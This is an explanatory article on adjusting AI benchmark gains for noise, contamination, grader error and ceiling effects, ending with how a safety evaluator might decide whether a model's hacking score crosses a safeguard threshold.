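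Using item-by-item results is an easier way to improve precision than adding new items. If the two models disagree on 20% of the 400 fresh items, the paired standard error is 2.2 points instead of 3.3. The same 5-point gain is then about 2.25 standard errors from zero, and combining it with the original expectation gives an estimate of 6.1 points. Unpaired scores would need about 870 items to reach the same precision.

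Two mistakes are common in setting the expectation. One is adjusting it after seeing the fresh results, which counts those results twice. The other is forgetting that the public gain also contains chance error. On a 500-item public test without paired results, that error alone is 2.7 points, nearly the whole standard deviation of 3. Adding 3 points of uncertainty about inflation raises the total to about 4 and lowers the estimate from 6.6 to 6.2.

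The older model also lost 4 points, so the fresh items may be harder, but that would not explain the smaller gain. On the probit scale, an increase in difficulty that lowers the older model's score from 70 to 66 would lower the newer model's from 80 to about 77, leaving a gain of 11 points.

### Why a fixed percentage doesn't work

Taking a flat 20%, say, off every reported score would be simpler, but it can never change a ranking. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists the top three models in September 2026 at 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. After the discount, they would score 77.6%, 77.1% and 77.0%. The first two models are three tasks apart out of 500, and the discount doesn't show how easily chance could have produced that difference.

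Applied to gains, a fixed percentage assumes that inflation grows in proportion to the gain. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a simple model of why it need not:

score = true quality + bias + noise/validity.

Bias is anything that systematically raises or lowers one model's score, such as contamination or tuning to the benchmark. A benchmark becomes less valid as models come to solve most of its items or as the items leak, which makes noise matter more.

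Bias that both models share needs no discount because it cancels out of the gain, but bias in the newer model alone may exceed the whole gain. Even the same leak affects models differently. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment, training on 100 leaked items raised one model's score by 12.5 points and another's by 46.

Sometimes a reported gain should be adjusted upward, because grading errors can hide part of it. Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, audited SWE-Bench Pro and found that its graders rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, VentureBeat reported in May 2026. If those rates were the same for two models, the measured gain between them would be 67.5% of the true gain (1 − 0.24 − 0.085). A reported gain of 10 points would then mean a true gain of about 15. In an audit of SWE-bench Verified that Liu and colleagues cite, removing faulty tasks raised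 average scores by 9.9%.

A ceiling has a similar effect, which Esposito and Zhang's equation leaves out. Gains near the top of the scale are already understated, so taking 20% off would understate them further.

### Which mistake costs more

Two people with the same estimate may reasonably act on different numbers. A buyer who discounts too little pays to switch to a newer model and doesn't get the promised improvement, while discounting too much means keeping the older model longer than necessary, which is usually easier to fix.

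If each point of overestimation costs an amount o and each point of underestimation costs u, the number to act on is the one that the true gain has a probability of

u/(u + o)

of falling below. When the two costs are equal, this is the middle of the range, 6.6 points in the worked case. For a buyer who loses three times as much by overestimating, it is the 25% point, or 5.1. If switching pays off only above 6 points, this buyer should wait, or first try both models on some of their own work.

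A safety evaluator often has the opposite problem. Suppose the same benchmark measures hacking skill, and a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model above 75%. The newer model scores 80% on the public test and 71% on the fresh one. The fresh score has a standard error of 2.3 points, so taken at face value, it leaves only about a 4% chance that the model is above the threshold.

But the developer set the threshold on the scale of the original test. If the older model's 4-point drop came entirely from harder items, a fresh score of 71% corresponds to almost 75% on the original, and the model has a nearly even chance of being over the threshold. Using the fresh score without this adjustment would discount the capability too much, and the model might not get the safeguards it needs. If the older model's score was inflated too, the adjustment should be smaller.

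The evaluator should call for the safeguards when the chance of being over the threshold exceeds

1/(1 + R),

where R is the cost of missing a dangerous capability divided by the cost of unnecessary safeguards. If a miss is ten times as costly, the cut-off is about 9%, so the safeguards apply at one half but not at 4%. If it is fifty times as costly, the cut-off is about 2%, and they apply either way. Unnecessary safeguards have a cost too, since they can delay useful products and make later warnings less credible, so R shouldn't be unlimited.

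Some of the usual reasons for a discount are also weaker here. A buyer is right to ignore points that a model earned by recalling a known solution, but a model that can recall a working attack may be dangerous even if it can't invent one. Faulty graders, short time limits and tests that have become too easy can hide ability. An evaluator who has corrected only for contamination has probably underestimated what the model can do.
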